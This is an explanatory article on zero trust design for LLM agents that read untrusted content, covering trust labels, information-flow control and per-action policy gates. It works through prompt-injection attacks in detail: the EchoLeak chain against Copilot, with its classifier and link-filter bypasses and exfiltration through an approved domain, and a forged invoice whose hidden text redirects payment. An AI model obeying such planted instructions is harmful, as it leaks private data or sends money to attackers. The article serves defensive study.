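# Zero Trust for LLM Agents That Read Untrusted Content: Trust Labels, Whole-Plan Review and Per-Action Gates

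## What is zero trust, and what goes wrong when an agent reads untrusted text?

Zero trust is a security model that grants no trust by default and checks every request for access on its own merits. It grew out of corporate network security, where a request may come from a person, a device or another program. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-207, is the standard description. A later NIST practice guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, follows the same principles.

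An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. It can answer an email, pay a bill or search a company's files, and these tasks often require it to read text that strangers wrote. Such text is a problem for zero trust because zero trust checks mainly who is asking for access and from what device.

### From the network perimeter to the single request

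The older approach defends a perimeter. A firewall separates the internal network from the internet, and a user who logs in on the inside can reach many files and services. An attacker who gets past the firewall can move easily from machine to machine, which security staff call lateral movement. The perimeter has also become hard to locate, since employees work from home on their own laptops and cloud providers store much of a company's data. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of security professionals, publicised the idea of relying less on network location. John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" while at the research firm Forrester.

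Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of ideas for deciding each request accurately and granting the least privilege it needs, on a network that the defender assumes is already compromised. They claim only that this reduces uncertainty.

The *policy decision point* decides whether to allow a request, and the *policy enforcement point*, which sits in the path of the request, carries out the decision. When an employee opens the payroll database, for example, the enforcement point holds the connection while the decision point checks the employee's identity, the state of the laptop, and perhaps the time and location against company policy. The enforcement point then opens or refuses the connection. In the NIST design, these components communicate over a control plane, separate from the data plane that carries the application's traffic, so an employee cannot change the access policy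 by typing into a payroll record.

The *implicit trust zone* is the area beyond the enforcement point, where everyone is trusted to the level of the last checkpoint. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport, where security staff screen passengers once, after which passengers, crew and employees mix freely around the gates. The checkpoint cannot apply further rules to people who have passed it, so a zero trust design moves checkpoints closer to the resources and keeps the zone as small as possible.

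The same publication lists seven tenets, which its authors present as an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. In plain words:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect. An organisation may include employees' own devices if they can reach its systems.
2. All communication needs protection, wherever it comes from. A place on the company's network earns a request nothing.
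3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the least privilege that the task needs. Permission to use one resource does not open another.
4. Access depends on a policy that takes changing conditions into account. The policy considers the identity of the requester, the application and the state of the device, and it may also consider behaviour and circumstances, such as the time of day or a reported attack.
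5. The organisation monitors the security of all the devices and applications that it owns or deals with. It trusts none of them inherently and may refuse connections from those with known flaws.
6. Authentication (establishing who is asking) and authorisation (establishing what they may do) come before access, and the organisation keeps re-evaluating trust while the session lasts.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its devices, its traffic and the requests it receives, and uses it to improve its policies.

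The tenets already apply to software. Rose and colleagues count applications and other non-human entities among the "subjects" that request access, so an agent can have its own identity and permissions. However, the attributes they list for judging a request describe the requester, its device and its surroundings, but not the text the requester has just read. Several of the tenets also need rewording before they fit an agent.

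### How an agent reads and acts

Suppose an employee gives an agent this task: "Pay this month's supplier invoices under $500 from my inbox and send me a summary." The agent has four tools. `read_inbox` returns the employee's emails, and `lookup_supplier` returns the company's own record of a supplier, including its bank account. `pay` transfers money, and `send_email` sends a message.

The model cannot run any of these tools by itself. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model that feeds it text, runs its tool calls and can refuse them. The harness first combines the operator's standing instructions, a description of the four tools and the employee's request. The model reads this and writes a short piece of text in an agreed format, which the harness recognises as a call to `read_inbox`. The harness runs the call and appends the emails to the text the model has already seen.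 The model reads the longer text and writes its next call, perhaps `lookup_supplier` with the name on the first invoice. This loop continues until the model writes a final answer instead of a call.

Everything in the loop passes through one *context window*, the sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) from which the model predicts what comes next. That sequence contains both the employee's request and the body of every email. The harness can insert markers to show where an email begins and ends, but the model processes them as more tokens in the same sequence. The model has no equivalent of the control plane in the NIST design, where rules travel separately from data.

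Programmers have solved a similar problem in other software. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by guaranteeing that the database engine never interprets the form's contents as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models allow no equivalent fix, because a database engine handles instructions and data differently, whereas a model only ever predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, mark the data sections or run a detector over incoming text. In his view, these methods all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one, and he thinks it quite possible that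 nobody will ever fully solve the problem. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise describes the attack as a problem that engineers have to keep working on.

### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

*Indirect prompt injection* is an attack that places instructions in content the agent will read while doing someone else's task. The attacker needs no account on the system and no contact with the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. Until then, researchers had generally assumed that the attacker was the person typing into the model. Greshake and colleagues argued that when a model processes text retrieved from outside, the effect is comparable to running arbitrary code, and they showed working attacks on Bing's chat assistant and on code-completion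 tools. Instructions on a web page affected the model in Bing's chat sidebar even when human visitors could not see them.

An attacker can put the text on a public web page for a search to retrieve, or email it to the victim. A user may also copy a passage from a website and paste it into the assistant without noticing that it contains the attacker's text. Greshake and colleagues also describe staged attacks, in which a short injection directs the model to fetch a longer one. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model whether each CV meets the requirements for a job, and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview.

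These are all examples of *untrusted content*, which is any text, image or data the agent reads that someone other than its user or operator could have written or altered. Even an honest email from a supplier is untrusted, because the supplier is neither the user nor the operator.

The underlying fault is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a "nearly true" episode at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the company had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing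 information.

Every check in this episode passed, since the compiler was the program it appeared to be and held the permission. Hardy argued that the compiler drew its authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to specify which authority it was using for a given file. Security engineers now call a privileged program a *confused deputy* if someone with fewer privileges can steer it into misusing its authority. Hardy proposed using capabilities, which are single tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it, so a customer with no right to the billing file would have had no token for it to give the compiler.

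David C applies the term "confused deputy" to language models, but he calls them "inherently confusable". Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, as Hardy did, but in David C's view designers can only make a model's confusion less likely and limit the damage. The comparison also understates what an attacker can do, because Hardy's customer could supply only a file name, while someone writing an email can supply an account number, a new step in the task and a plausible explanation for both.

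### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how such an attack can run from start to finish in a commercial product. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the mail, files and chats that the employee is allowed to read. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. Ravia (2025) gives the discoverers' account in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) present the attack chain as a case study in *EchoLeak*.

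The attacker emails an employee instructions that seem meant for the employee and never mention an AI. This wording was enough to get past Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts. The email is long and repeats the instructions under many headings, such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, to raise the chance that Copilot will retrieve it. When the employee asks Copilot about one of those subjects, Copilot places the email in its context next to the company's internal material. The instructions tell the model to write the most sensitive item it can find there into the web address of an image.

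Two more defences should have stopped the attacker from receiving the secret in that address. Copilot removed external links from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. The employee's browser loaded images automatically, but only from approved domains, so the attacker routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. That service then fetched the attacker's address, with the secret inside it. The employee didn't click on anything, and another planted instruction kept Copilot from citing the email as a source.

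EchoLeak stood out because it didn't need the user to click anything. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. In that attack, an email also made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, but the user had to click the link. The software developer Willison (2025) considers EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He expects the same result wherever a system combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a route for sending data out.

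Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, but Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that anyone used it in a real attack. They also report that Microsoft repaired its servers in May 2025, before the flaw was publicly disclosed on 11 June. GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities, lists two severity scores for the flaw: 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The scores differ partly because Microsoft judged that the harm extends beyond the vulnerable component.

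### Injections on the public web

Attackers outside the laboratory are trying the technique too, so far without much skill. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) reported a search of Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google first searched for typical phrases, such as those telling an AI to ignore its instructions. Most of the hits were harmless, because security articles and research papers quote the same phrases. Google then used its Gemini model to pick out text that looked out of place on its page, and human reviewers checked the results.

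Many of the remaining injections were pranks, such as invisible text telling an assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, and some wanted assistants to recommend their business over a competitor's. Others tried to keep agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections aimed to steal data, and several sites carried commands to delete the files on the user's machine. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work and found little sign of the more advanced methods that researchers had published.

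The malicious category nevertheless grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google reports this relative increase without the underlying counts, so it is hard to say how much malicious text there is. The search would also have missed unusual wording, and the archive leaves out most social media and all private email, the channel that EchoLeak used and that the invoice task depends on. The figures are better evidence that people are experimenting with attacks than of how often an agent will encounter one, and they do not measure how often attacks succeed.

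### When every check passes

Suppose one email in the employee's inbox looks like a $480 invoice from a regular supplier. Below the total, in white text on a white background, an attacker has written that the supplier has changed banks, that its stored record is out of date and that payment should go to the account given in the email. If the model follows this text, it skips `lookup_supplier` and produces a call to `pay` with the attacker's account number.

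A conventional zero trust system would approve that request. The agent presents valid credentials and runs on a managed, fully patched server. The employee has authorised it to make payments, and the amount is below $500. SANS, a security training organisation, points out that the usual checks on user, device, source and resource can all pass even though someone has subverted what the agent is trying to do. In the invoice case, the payment service receives an amount and an account number from an authorised agent, but no record that the account number came from an email or that the email's sender, rather than the employee, supplied the reason for using it.

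## Which zero trust rules carry over to agents, and which must change?

Much of zero trust applies to agents unchanged. The payment service still has to confirm that a request comes from the company's own agent, the connection must be encrypted, and the company needs a log of what the agent did. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, reinterpret the seven NIST tenets with an agent as the requester. For several tenets, the main change is a longer inventory. The agent's tools, its stored memory and the server that runs the model become resources to protect, and the model's version must also be monitored. The rules on least privilege, assumed compromise, sessions and verification need more work because they suit a requester whose purpose stays the same whatever it reads.

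NIST described part of this problem in 2020. Section 5.7 of *Zero Trust Architecture* covers AI and other software agents that manage security on a company's network, which it calls non-person entities (NPEs). Rose and colleagues warn that an attacker may "induce or coerce an NPE to perform some task" for which the attacker has no privilege. This is Hardy's confused deputy, but they consider only agents that administer security, and they assume the attacker can interact with the agent. The sender of a planted email only has to leave text for the agent to find. The only weakness they explain is that a software agent may log in with a simple key where a human administrator would need several factors. A stronger login would not help the invoice agent, which has already logged in properly.

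### Least privilege for one task

The third NIST tenet already limits privileges to what the task needs, but practice is looser. Darapaneni and colleagues describe how most companies treat software identities: a developer creates an account with standing permissions and long-lived credentials, and nobody reviews it afterwards. An agent that simply inherits the employee's rights has the same problem. The invoice task needs much less than the employee's account might plausibly allow:

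| Tool | What the employee's account allows | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | Every message in the mailbox | Messages received this month |
| `lookup_supplier` | Every supplier's record | Records of suppliers that sent an invoice |
| `pay` | Payments to any account | Payments under $500 to the account on the supplier's record |
| `send_email` | Any message to any address | One summary, to the employee |

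Darapaneni and colleagues would express the right-hand column as a short-lived token given to the agent. The token specifies the person the agent acts for, the task, the permitted tools and kinds of action, the destinations to which the agent may send data, a spending limit and an expiry time. An agent that hands work to another agent can pass on only a subset of these rights. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for delegated access, already has a procedure for exchanging one token for another that lets its holder act on someone's behalf, so this part of the proposal needs little new technology. Somebody still has to derive the right-hand column from a one-sentence request, and the entry for `pay` works only if every supplier's account is already on record.

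### Assuming that the model is under an attacker's influence

A zero trust network design requires every device to behave as if an attacker were already on the network. For an agent, the same assumption applies to the context window, starting when text from an outsider enters it. Before `read_inbox` runs, the model has read nothing that an outsider wrote. Once it has read an email, the harness should treat everything the model writes as text that an attacker may have shaped, even if there is no sign of an attack.

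Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, give this assumption a formal basis. They consider a system in which instructions and untrusted content reach a learned model in a single stream, and the model decides from the text alone which parts to obey. They claim that some attacker-written text will then pass for a genuine instruction with non-zero probability, because the attacker can write anything the model can read, including convincing imitations of the markers that set off the operator's instructions. They only sketch a proof, and the probability may be very small, so the result rules out a guarantee but doesn't predict how often attacks succeed. They conclude that the model should only propose actions, and that deterministic software outside it should decide which ones run.

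Untrusted content can also affect later sessions because, as Bhattarai and Vu point out, it can steer what an agent stores as well as what it does. If the invoice agent saves an attacker's claim that a supplier has changed banks, next month's session will start with that claim in its context window.

### From the session to the action

NIST's third tenet allows access for a session based on a check of the requester that may have happened only "sometime recently". That is reasonable for an employee, whose reasons for opening the payroll database seldom change between queries, but an agent's reasons can change with the next email it reads. A check at the start of the invoice task would approve an agent that had read nothing hostile yet. The agent makes the payment several calls later, by which time it may have read a malicious email.

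Darapaneni and colleagues therefore move the enforcement point from data reads to tool calls, with a fresh decision for each call. In their hypothetical example, a procurement agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees places forty bad ones, following an instruction from a vendor's catalogue page. As with the forged invoice, every conventional check passes.

The NIST term "subject" already covers software, so the book overstates how much it differs from NIST when it describes the subject as a user or a device. Rose and colleagues also count machinery that acts on the physical world among the resources. An agent's tool call fits their scheme as a request for a resource, but the scheme has no place to record why the agent made the request.

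As the book acknowledges, checking each action separately can also miss harm caused by a series of permitted actions. For example, ten payments of $480 to the same supplier would each pass a $500 limit. A spending ceiling for the whole task would catch them, but only if someone had anticipated the problem and set one.

### Whose instruction caused the action

The zero trust rule "verify explicitly" means that a system should check a request against evidence rather than assume it is sound. For an agent, the evidence has to include whose instruction led to the action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts, since a valid credential does not determine which actions the agent may take.

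Darapaneni and colleagues write this into a policy that allows an action, sends it to a person or denies it, depending partly on where the instruction came from. If it came from the user, the agent may read and draft by itself, but a person reviews every order, payment and deletion because nobody can undo them. If it came from retrieved content, the policy denies anything irreversible and sends even reads to a person. Darapaneni and colleagues ran the policy on 84 combinations of action, value and source, and report that it allowed 7, sent 42 to review and denied 35. These counts conflict with their description of the policy, which would allow 12 combinations for reads and drafts alone, so they are only a rough guide to the reviewers' workload.

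The source of an instruction is also difficult to establish, though the book assumes that the software running the agent can identify it. A harness can track where each piece of text came from, but it cannot determine which text caused the model to write a particular call, because the model reads everything together. The payment in the invoice task also has two causes, since the employee asked the agent to pay invoices and an email supplied the invoice. If the harness attributes the payment to the employee, the attacker's account number may go through with it, but if it attributes the payment to the email, the policy will refuse to pay an honest supplier. A workable rule has to treat the decision to pay separately from the values in the payment.

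### Four conditions for carrying out the user's intent

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) make that separation in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*. They start from compilers, which translate source code into instructions a machine can run. A compiler is correct if its output behaves as the source code prescribes, and they want an agent's actions to follow the user's intent in the same way. They call this property *intent-to-execution integrity*, and it consists of four conditions that must all hold.

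*Instruction Integrity* requires every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. The user may delegate. For example, if the user tells the agent to follow a recipe, the recipe's steps count as authorised within the scope of that request. An agent violates the condition if, when asked to summarise an email, it obeys a line in the email telling it to forward all files to an attacker.

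*Data Flow Integrity* concerns the values in a tool call. The system must mark sensitive data when the agent reads it, keep the marks across sessions and block any call that would send the data to an unauthorised destination. In the paper's example, a user wants help debugging an application and tells the agent to email a report on it to a colleague. An instruction planted in a log file makes the agent add the contents of `.env`, a configuration file that often holds passwords and keys. Checking only the choice of action would not catch this, because the user asked for a report to be sent to that colleague.

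*Judgment Integrity* covers the conclusions an agent reaches. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the untrusted content and *J*(*q*, *d*) the agent's conclusion. Let δ be an addition to the content that would not change the answer of a correct reasoner. The condition is then

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*),

where *d* ⊕ δ is the content with the addition. The example is an agent that reviews a scientific paper and gives it too high a score because the paper describes itself as the best work in its field. Such text can succeed without containing an instruction or causing a forbidden tool call.

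*Tool Integrity* requires every piece of software the agent uses to do only what its documentation declares. A third-party image generator would violate this rule if it contained hidden code that read the user's SSH key, a login credential, and sent it to a remote server. This attack works even if the model has read nothing hostile.

Qu and colleagues argue that the four conditions are sufficient because together they protect every stage an attacker could target. At any step, an agent is reasoning about data, constructing an action or executing one. Judgment Integrity protects the reasoning. When the agent constructs an action, Instruction Integrity protects the choice of tool and Data Flow Integrity protects the values passed to it. Tool Integrity protects the execution. None of the eleven defences they assess meets all four conditions.

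In the invoice attack, the agent breaks Instruction Integrity when it follows advice in the email to skip `lookup_supplier`, and Data Flow Integrity when it passes an account number from the email to `pay`. It is less clear how to apply Judgment Integrity. If the supplier has changed banks, the sentence saying so is relevant and should affect the agent's conclusion, but it should not if an attacker invented the change. The equation defines the right behaviour in both cases, but using it in a harness requires already knowing whether the change is real.

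### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A simpler test is to count an agent's capabilities. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) uses "lethal trifecta" for the combination he had seen in EchoLeak and similar attacks: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He advises users never to combine all three. He argues that removing external communication usually reduces usefulness the least, and he welcomed Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released for ChatGPT in June 2026, because it uses fixed rules to limit outbound network requests. OpenAI acknowledges that planted text can still make the answer wrong in that mode.

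The trifecta describes the theft of data, so it does not quite fit an attacker who wants a payment. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens it. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

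An agent that needs all three and cannot start again with a fresh context window must not act autonomously. It needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

The invoice task needs all three. The agent reads mail from strangers, has access to the inbox and the payment system, and transfers money and sends a message. To remove [A], the company could let the agent read mail only from regular suppliers. The forged invoice appeared to come from one, so the company would also have to detect forged senders, and even then it would miss an attacker who had taken over a supplier's real mailbox. Removing [B] would leave the agent with no invoices and no way to pay them. Restricting [C] is more practical. The agent could send its summary only to the employee and prepare payments for the employee to confirm. Meta accepts both kinds of restriction in its examples.

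Confirmation protects the company only if the employee notices what is wrong. Willison reports on a study Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent and one of its permission requests was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Coding agents ask for permission far more often than an invoice agent would, so an employee with five payments to approve may do better. The screen would still have to show the account on record beside the one in the request, because an approval box with only the supplier's name and the amount would look normal even if the account were wrong.

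Starting a new session does not by itself keep untrusted content out. One session could read the emails and list the invoices, and a second, with an empty context window, could pay them. If the list includes the account number from the email, untrusted content has entered the second session too, and all three properties are present again. The split would stop this particular attack if the list held only each supplier's name and the amount, and the second session took the account number from the company's record.

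The rule can also be too lenient. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objects that Meta's diagram marks the combination of [A] and [C] as safe, although an agent without access to private data can still do harm if it changes things on an attacker's instructions. Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most serious consequences, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

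Newer evidence challenges the premise that one capability must be removed. The same Anthropic publication describes an outside company's test of auto mode, an automatic alternative to asking the user for each approval. The testers made 720 injection attempts across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a second package before running the tests. If the second package is malicious, the agent leaks data by following what looks like a routine setup step. The test is good evidence about those 72 scenarios, but Anthropic commissioned it, and a measured rate cannot provide the guarantee that removing a capability does.

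### Are narrow permissions enough?

Some security practitioners see less need for new rules. DZone's *Non-Human Identity Security Strategy for Zero Trust Architecture* reads the NIST standard as requiring the same authentication, authorisation and access control for software identities as for people, and recommends eliminating long-lived credentials. If this argument is extended to prompt injection, a hijacked agent is one more compromised account, and zero trust already limits the damage from those. Rose and colleagues support part of this. They expect a well-built system to stop a compromised account from reaching resources outside its normal purview, but add that an attacker with a human resources employee's credentials may still be able to open the employee database.

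In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite position, saying that for agents on the shared supercomputers scientists use, checking who requests access, and in what context, is "necessary but insufficient". Their central case is the *hijacked authorised agent*. Authentication would stop an impostor, and authorisation would restrain a malicious agent with few rights, but a hijacked agent has its user's valid login and file permissions. The site also has to allow the agent's encrypted connection to its language model, and the agent can send stolen data out through that connection.

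Part of that danger comes from permissions that are too broad. Li and colleagues note that supercomputer file systems usually organise access by user, so an agent working on one project can read the files of every other project its user belongs to. They concede that a properly segmented system would require separate authorisation for each project. Their own defence, AEGIS, also consists largely of narrow permissions. It uses the task to set the allowed files, network destinations, tools and data volumes, then monitors the agent and intervenes when it exceeds those limits. Even though they were fitted to the task, the limits alone detected only 75% of attacks in tests, and AEGIS needed signatures of known injection patterns to detect them all. The researchers wrote the attacks themselves, so these figures may not carry over to other attackers.

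The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because much depends on how precisely a permission can describe an action. A general permission to use `pay` would let the forged invoice through, but a permission to pay only the account on the supplier's record would stop it, regardless of how the model judged the invoice or whose instruction it was following. Qu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Progent, a system that enforces least-privilege rules on tool calls and their arguments. It gives firm guarantees for the data restrictions specified in its rules, but it stops an injected instruction only if carrying it out would break those rules, and it does not protect the agent's judgment.

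Narrow permissions are therefore enough where every action they allow is acceptable even if an attacker chooses it. An agent that can only read public pages and show its user a summary nearly meets this condition, if the user can tolerate a misleading summary. So does the invoice agent when it pays only known suppliers at known accounts, although an attacker could still inflate a $48 bill to $480. A new supplier's first invoice is harder because the company has no account on record, so the permission must either forbid the payment or allow an account number that arrived by email. If it allows the payment, a genuine request and a forged one can be identical in tool, amount and format, so the policy decision point needs a record of where the account number came from and whether anyone has checked it.

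## What should a trust label record, and how should it spread?

A *trust label* is metadata in which the harness records where a piece of content came from and what it may influence. If the account number in a forged invoice had such a label, the policy decision point could use the number's origin as grounds to refuse the payment. Most designs use two labels. The *integrity label* records how far the agent may rely on the content, and the *confidentiality label* records who may see it. A stranger's account number has low integrity but may not be secret, while a payroll file may be both reliable and secret. The technique comes from *information-flow control*, a field of computer security concerned with tracking data through a program rather than checking only who opens it.

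### Assigning the first label

The simplest scheme labels by source, so everything `read_inbox` returns is untrusted and everything `lookup_supplier` returns is trusted. A finer scheme labels by author, so a colleague's email and a stranger's get different labels. A still finer one labels each field of a result. Designers also differ about what to label. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) covers eight labelling papers, of which four label data or input sources and two label the agents themselves.

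Labeling by source works badly when one source mixes many authors. An inbox holds mail from colleagues and strangers, so a single label for all of it must be "untrusted". GitHub's issue trackers have the same problem, and Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a compromise that GitHub has adopted in the server that agents use to access it. Files and issues from a public repository are labeled public and untrusted, and those from a private repository are labeled private and trusted. This rule is easy to apply, but if an employee pastes a bug report from a customer's email into a private repository, the customer's text counts as trusted.

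Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, allow each field to have its own label. The sender writes the body of an email, but mail servers can authenticate the sender's address, and outsiders can't tamper with some system-generated timestamps. On this view, those fields can be trusted even though the body can't. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, instead count a value as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can cause it to change. This includes a timestamp, because the author chooses when to post. Their rule marks more content as untrusted, but people can apply it consistently because they don't have to judge whether a value could carry an attack. The choice of rule affects the invoice agent, which uses an email's date to decide whether the invoice belongs to this month.

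A label with two levels is easy to reason about but cannot express degrees of trust. Some systems instead use sets of people, listing everyone who could have written the data or everyone who may read it. A rule could then accept an account number only if nobody outside the finance department could have changed it. But somebody has to keep those sets accurate, and they often start as guesses. Costa and colleagues infer the readers of an email from its sender and recipients, although one of them may have shared it more widely.

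The author of a tool, or whoever connects it to the agent, usually sets the labels. The planning model should not set them, because it may already have read the text it would be labeling.

### A verified sender is not a trusted author

Mail servers can use the DMARC standard to check that a message comes from the domain in its sender's address. A pass gives the harness good reason to trust the sender field, but not the body. An attacker who has broken into the supplier's mailbox passes the check. So does one who registers a domain that differs from the supplier's by a single letter, because the message does come from that domain. An honest supplier may also quote or forward text that someone else wrote.

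Seip and colleagues tried lookalike senders, among other attacks, on commercial models. They ran ten tasks they considered hard through Anthropic's computer-use service, with its default safety classifiers on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times by sending a sales report to an impersonator instead of the intended colleague.

Even a perfect identity check would not show what the sender has the authority to decide. A supplier can tell the company what it owes, but the company decides which account to pay. The body of a genuine email should therefore stay untrusted, and the harness can record the verified address separately for a policy to use.

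### The lattice and the join rule

An agent constantly combines data from different sources, so it needs a rule for labelling the result. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) provides the standard approach. Its labels are ordered, and *a* ⊑ *b* means that *b* is at least as restrictive as *a*. The *join* of two labels, *a* ⊔ *b*, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Their *meet* is the most restrictive label that is no more restrictive than either. A *lattice* is an ordered set in which any two elements have a join and a meet.

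For integrity, the smallest useful lattice has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U, so T ⊔ U = U. For confidentiality, the label can be the set of permitted readers. The join of two labels is then the intersection of their sets, since only people who may read both sources should read something made from both. If the label is a set of possible writers, the join is the union, because anyone who could have altered either source could have affected the result.

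*Label propagation* is the rule by which anything computed from labelled content receives a label of its own. If a tool or a model computes *y* from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, then

ℓ(*y*) = ℓ(*x*₁) ⊔ ℓ(*x*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*x*ₙ),

where ℓ(*x*) is the label of *x*. Under this rule, no amount of summarising or rewriting makes a label less restrictive. Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) sets a related rule for access, which forbids a high-integrity process to read low-integrity data. Seip and colleagues point out that indirect prompt injection violates this very property.

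Untrusted data can also affect a task without appearing in any argument. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that persist across several requests, covers this case by labelling choices as well as values. If untrusted data determines whether a step runs or what a loop runs over, every step inside that branch or loop inherits the untrusted label. (SPA orders integrity the other way round, so its formula uses a meet where this one uses a join.)

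### The fields of one invoice

The table applies these rules to a $480 invoice. It treats the employee's request as trusted and public, as Costa and colleagues do by default, and assumes that only the employee and the finance staff may see the company's supplier records.

| Data | Who determines it | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request to pay invoices | The employee | T | Anyone |
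| Sender's domain, after a DMARC check | The mail server | T | Employee, sender |
| Supplier's name on the invoice | The sender | U | Employee, sender |
| Amount, $480 | The sender | U | Employee, sender |
| Account number in the email | The sender | U | Employee, sender |
| Account number on record | The company | T | Employee, finance staff |

A summary that mentions the amount and the account on record has the integrity label U ⊔ T = U. Its permitted readers are {employee, sender} ∩ {employee, finance staff} = {employee}, so the harness can let the agent send it only to the employee, as the task requires.

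The payment is harder because a call to `pay` with the account on record and the amount from the email has the joined label U. A policy that requires a trusted label for the whole call would therefore refuse every invoice, including legitimate ones. A better policy sets a separate requirement for each argument. The account must be trusted, but the amount may be untrusted if it is under $500. This policy allows the legitimate invoice and blocks payment to the forged account number.

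Even under this policy, the join rule makes the account number on record untrusted, because the agent looks it up by passing `lookup_supplier` the supplier's name, which came from the email. The company can make an exception and treat the tool's output as trusted whatever its input, on the grounds that an email's author can influence which supplier's record the agent retrieves but not what the record contains. An attacker could then at worst cause a payment to the wrong genuine supplier. SPA's rule for loops would need another exception, because the emails determine how many payments the agent makes.

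### Over-labelling

Joins only add restrictions, so a long task tends to end with everything untrusted. Suppose each read has an independent 10% chance of returning something untrusted. The probability that the context is still clean is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, after ten reads and about 12% after twenty. Real reads are not independent, and the invoice task is worse than this example because the first call to `read_inbox` will almost certainly return mail from outside.

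*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the end state "label explosion", in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels stop being useful. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* notes that over-labelling is common in systems that carry labels through every operation. The harness then has to block most actions or ask the employee to approve them, and frequent requests make careless approval more likely.

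### Can a harness track influence inside the model?

Over-labelling comes partly from assuming that a model's output depends on everything in its context window. If the harness could determine which messages influenced the output, it could label the output based on those alone.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes explicit influence, where fragments of the source appear in the output, from implicit influence, where the source affects a decision without appearing in it. Explicit influence is easier to detect. If an account number moves from an email into a call to `pay`, a harness could find it by comparing text. That comparison would miss the influence of a sentence that persuades the model to skip `lookup_supplier`. The labels in this design record the source, the time of the read and a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests similar "soft"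 labels that measure how much information an output carries about each input.

Scores are awkward to enforce because someone has to choose a threshold below which the harness ignores a source, and an attacker can look for text that changes the decision but scores below it. In 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a firmer method, described by Costa and colleagues, which identifies the messages that influenced a reply and has the model generate the reply again using only those messages. The new reply can carry a less restrictive label because the model did not see the other messages, although they may still have affected which messages the method selected. A later system, RTBAS, estimates influence from the model's attention (the weights it gives to different tokens) or by asking another model to judge it.

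*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) treats the model as contaminated from the moment it reads anything untrusted, rather than estimating how much each text influenced it. It holds that whether a text materially influenced a later decision is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can answer correctly in every case. Estimates can still be useful, and may be good enough to highlight doubtful sentences in a summary. For an irreversible payment, though, the safe assumption is that everything the model read may have influenced it. The designer can then gain more by controlling what the model reads than by estimating what influenced the payment.

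### How FIDES works

Costa and colleagues built FIDES at Microsoft to do this. It adds labels to the messages, tool calls, arguments and results in the usual agent loop. The harness also keeps a running label for the context, which is the join of the labels on all the messages the model has seen. It gives that label to whatever the model writes next.

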